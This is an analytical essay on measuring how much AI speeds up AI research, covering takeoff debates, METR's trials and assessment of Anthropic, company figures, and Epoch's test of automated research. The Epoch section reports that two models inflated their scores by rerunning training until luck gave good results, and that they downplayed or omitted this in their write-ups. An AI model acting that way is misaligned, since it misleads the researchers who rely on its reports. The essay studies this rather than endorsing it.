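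In the comments on *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, readers argued about what the cases implied for takeoff. One said they fit a continuous takeoff, in which AI does a little of AI research, then 60% of it, then 90%, then 98%, and finally all of it. Another, who put their belief in hard takeoff at "like 50%", replied that hard takeoff predicted the same cases just as well.

A third commenter applied Bayes' rule, under which evidence should raise our confidence in whichever theory made that evidence more probable. On the fast view, self-improvement could by then have led to either modest progress or a takeoff, while on the slow view only modest progress was likely. People had seen modest progress and no takeoff, so the evidence favoured the slow view.

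The believer in hard takeoff answered that nobody on that side had expected minor productivity tools to set off runaway improvement by 2022, so its absence was not a failed prediction. Someone else countered that fast-takeoff models predict less useful help from AI before the jump, which would make each useful tool slight evidence for a slow takeoff. The believer doubted this too, on the grounds that the two sides disagree about how sharply progress will speed up rather than how capable AI should be today. The believer had once spent about an hour with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra looking for disagreements about the next five years, and had struggled to find any.

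Suppose, to use invented numbers, that what people saw in 2022 (many small cases and no jump) had a 95% probability under the slow view and 80% under the fast view. Someone who started undecided, at 50% for each view, should then move to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, for slow takeoff. If the believer in hard takeoff is right and the evidence was equally probable under both views, nobody should change their estimate. To bring an undecided person to 90%, the evidence would need a probability of only about 11% under the fast view, and no one in the thread offered a reason to put it that low.

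The length of the list does not help, because the entries are not independent evidence. Anyone who knew about the first ten would have expected more of the same, whichever side they were on. Applying the same ratio separately to each of the 39 entries would take an undecided person to 99.9% for slow takeoff, which would overstate the evidence.

The Bayesian argument is therefore valid, but it should change people's estimates only slightly. It would have been stronger if people on both sides had written down beforehand how much help from AI they expected at each stage. A lack of visible acceleration early on is especially poor evidence against self-amplifying progress if Burtsev is right that such progress can begin before anyone sees it accelerate. Fast progress can also mislead, since more chips and more staff can speed up research without making it self-amplifying. Distinguishing self-amplifying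 progress from other progress would require measuring how much each successive generation of AI adds to the research that produces the next.

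## How much AI speeds up AI research

Woodside's 39 cases are not enough to calculate the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. A reader would also need to know how much of the total work each case affects and how much faster AI makes that part. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for instance, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Dozens of cases like that could speed up research less than a single tool that every researcher uses all day.

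Suppose AI affects a share p of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and makes that share s times faster. Then

research speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the time the work takes now, as a share of the time it took before. If AI doubles the speed of 30% of the work, that part takes 15% of the original time and the rest still takes 70%, for a total of 85%. This is a speed-up of about 1.18 times. Even if AI did that 30% instantly, the speed-up would be only about 1.43 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

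| Share of work affected | AI makes it 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, when a kind of work takes less effort, people do more of it, including tasks they would have skipped before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which its Anthropic Institute published in June 2026, gives an example. In April, the company's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on this without AI, so AI did not save Anthropic four years. Such work is still part of AI's contribution, but counting all the time a person would have needed for it overstates that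 contribution.

### Controlled experiments

A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure how much faster AI makes a given kind of work. In early 2025 METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced open-source developers work through 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

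The slowdown is weak evidence about AI research today. The sample was small, the tools are nearly two years old, and maintaining a familiar open-source project isn't much like training a language model. Google's randomized trial had already suggested a speedup. The gap between how fast developers thought they were and how fast they actually were is more important, because many later figures rely on people's own estimates.

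METR also ran an AI agent on a few of the trial's tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review, so a study that relied on automatic tests alone would have greatly overstated how useful the agent was.

METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but concluded that the results were unreliable. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR attributes this mainly to the growing number of developers who refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who refuse are the ones AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the benefit. A fair control group becomes harder to find as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once.

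METR now has to rely partly on surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI, which is different from how much faster they were working. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved a week of work, but the dashboard may not be worth a week of work. The average answer was about twice as much value, though after the 2025 trial it is hard to know how far to trust that estimate.

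### Company figures

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company also found that human code review had become a new bottleneck, which is consistent with Amdahl's law.

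In the formula, p is a share of the time that research used to take. The 80% figure can't be used for p because it is a share of code, and researchers also have to think, read, argue and wait for experiments.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more productive researchers become when they produce eight times as much code, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of everything else. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code makes each researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

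The speed-up formula would not allow this, because with p at 50% it can never give more than 2. It is the special case of Kwa's more general model in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work. In that case, researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code, however fast AI let them write it. Since they wrote eight times as much, Kwa infers that code can partly replace other kinds of work, perhaps because researchers can try more ideas instead of thinking longer about which one to try.

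This inference depends on the new code being as useful as the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the increase at Anthropic is in the middle of that range, its real output grew by a factor of about 4.4, and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. People also use AI to write code they barely need. Kwa's colleagues have used it to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone speed up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of about 2.5.

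Research speeds up less than researchers do, because it also needs computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested a formula that gives computing power slightly less weight than labour. Under this formula, if researchers work 2.8 times as fast, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

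In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with its model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Under Greenblatt's formula, that increase should have slightly more than doubled the pace of research. Yet in April Anthropic judged that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gains or the formula gives labour too much weight. Anthropic suspected some overestimation and cited METR's research on the subject.

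In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to explain what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR said that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

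### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside assessor can avoid some of these problems by measuring how fast a company's models improve instead of asking how productive its staff feel. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

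METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

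METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The same calculation with METR's wider range gives about 1.2 to 2.6. These figures are relative to Anthropic's recent past, when AI was already helping a little, so the speed-up compared with no AI would be somewhat higher.

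The effect on researchers may be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, so better algorithms must arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding those algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Kwa's estimate for coding agents in the spring was about 2.5. Anthropic's models improved in between, and Kwa counted only help with code, but much of the difference comes from the assumptions each used to get from the data to an estimate.

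The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputed METR's figure on LessWrong, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar doubling in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, using reinforcement learning to train them to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because agents then were not good enough. Anthropic's acceleration came about a year later and was about the same size, so perhaps Anthropic was just getting the same benefit from the same training method.

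This is a serious alternative. It fits METR's finding that the acceleration is only 1.4 times when models from all developers are included, as we would expect if one company was catching up. METR said the gap between this figure and the one for Anthropic alone could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR accepted that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but disputes that they explain the current pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that METR's reasons for disputing this are redacted.

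A different objection is that the published scores show a single jump, when Anthropic built the much larger Mythos model, and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this was a defensible reading of the public models' scores but that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. Those scores do not rule out a jump combined with a lasting increase in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well.

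Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the acceleration makes self-amplifying progress more likely whether or not AI labour caused it. If extra AI labour was not the cause, a given amount of research must be producing more progress than people had thought. If it was the cause, the result counts against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out any gain from labour, since computing power had not grown any faster than before. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later.

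The redactions limit what outsiders can conclude. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that too. The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

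### Tests of research ability

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are building automated AI researchers. Epoch AI tested how close current models are by asking them to do a whole research project alone. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing training method to improve on, but no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the technique.

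On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training times, the part that counted achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. The 2026 audit of self-improvement studies warns about this kind of selection by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. A person would have to check all such work carefully, which would take up some of the time it was supposed to save.

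Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so knowing the idea was not enough to reproduce it.

Epoch tested one project, and a model that can't complete a whole project alone may still save researchers a lot of time. The test is therefore better evidence about how close AI is to fully automating research than about how much it speeds research up. The test will also keep needing new papers, because each generation of models learns about the old papers in training.

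Anthropic's own tests had much better results, mostly because people had fixed the goal and the scoring. When it asked models to make a small training program run faster, the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that this is not a speedup of real training. In another project, Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers who spent about a week on the problem closed 23%. But people had chosen the problem for the agents, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

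Anthropic also tested models' judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showing the models only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude judged that Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. The first result was likely to favour the models, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor.

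### What outsiders can check

Many of the missing numbers can come only from the companies. Kwa wants data on how researchers divide their time, and measures of code that go beyond line counts. METR has recommended that Anthropic run larger staff surveys with finer-grained answers, and report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

In *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, proposed its own indicators for tracking the automation of AI research. CSET found that public evidence was patchy and depended on what companies chose to disclose.

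That was still true at the end of the year. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, the chair of a committee in the British Parliament, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".
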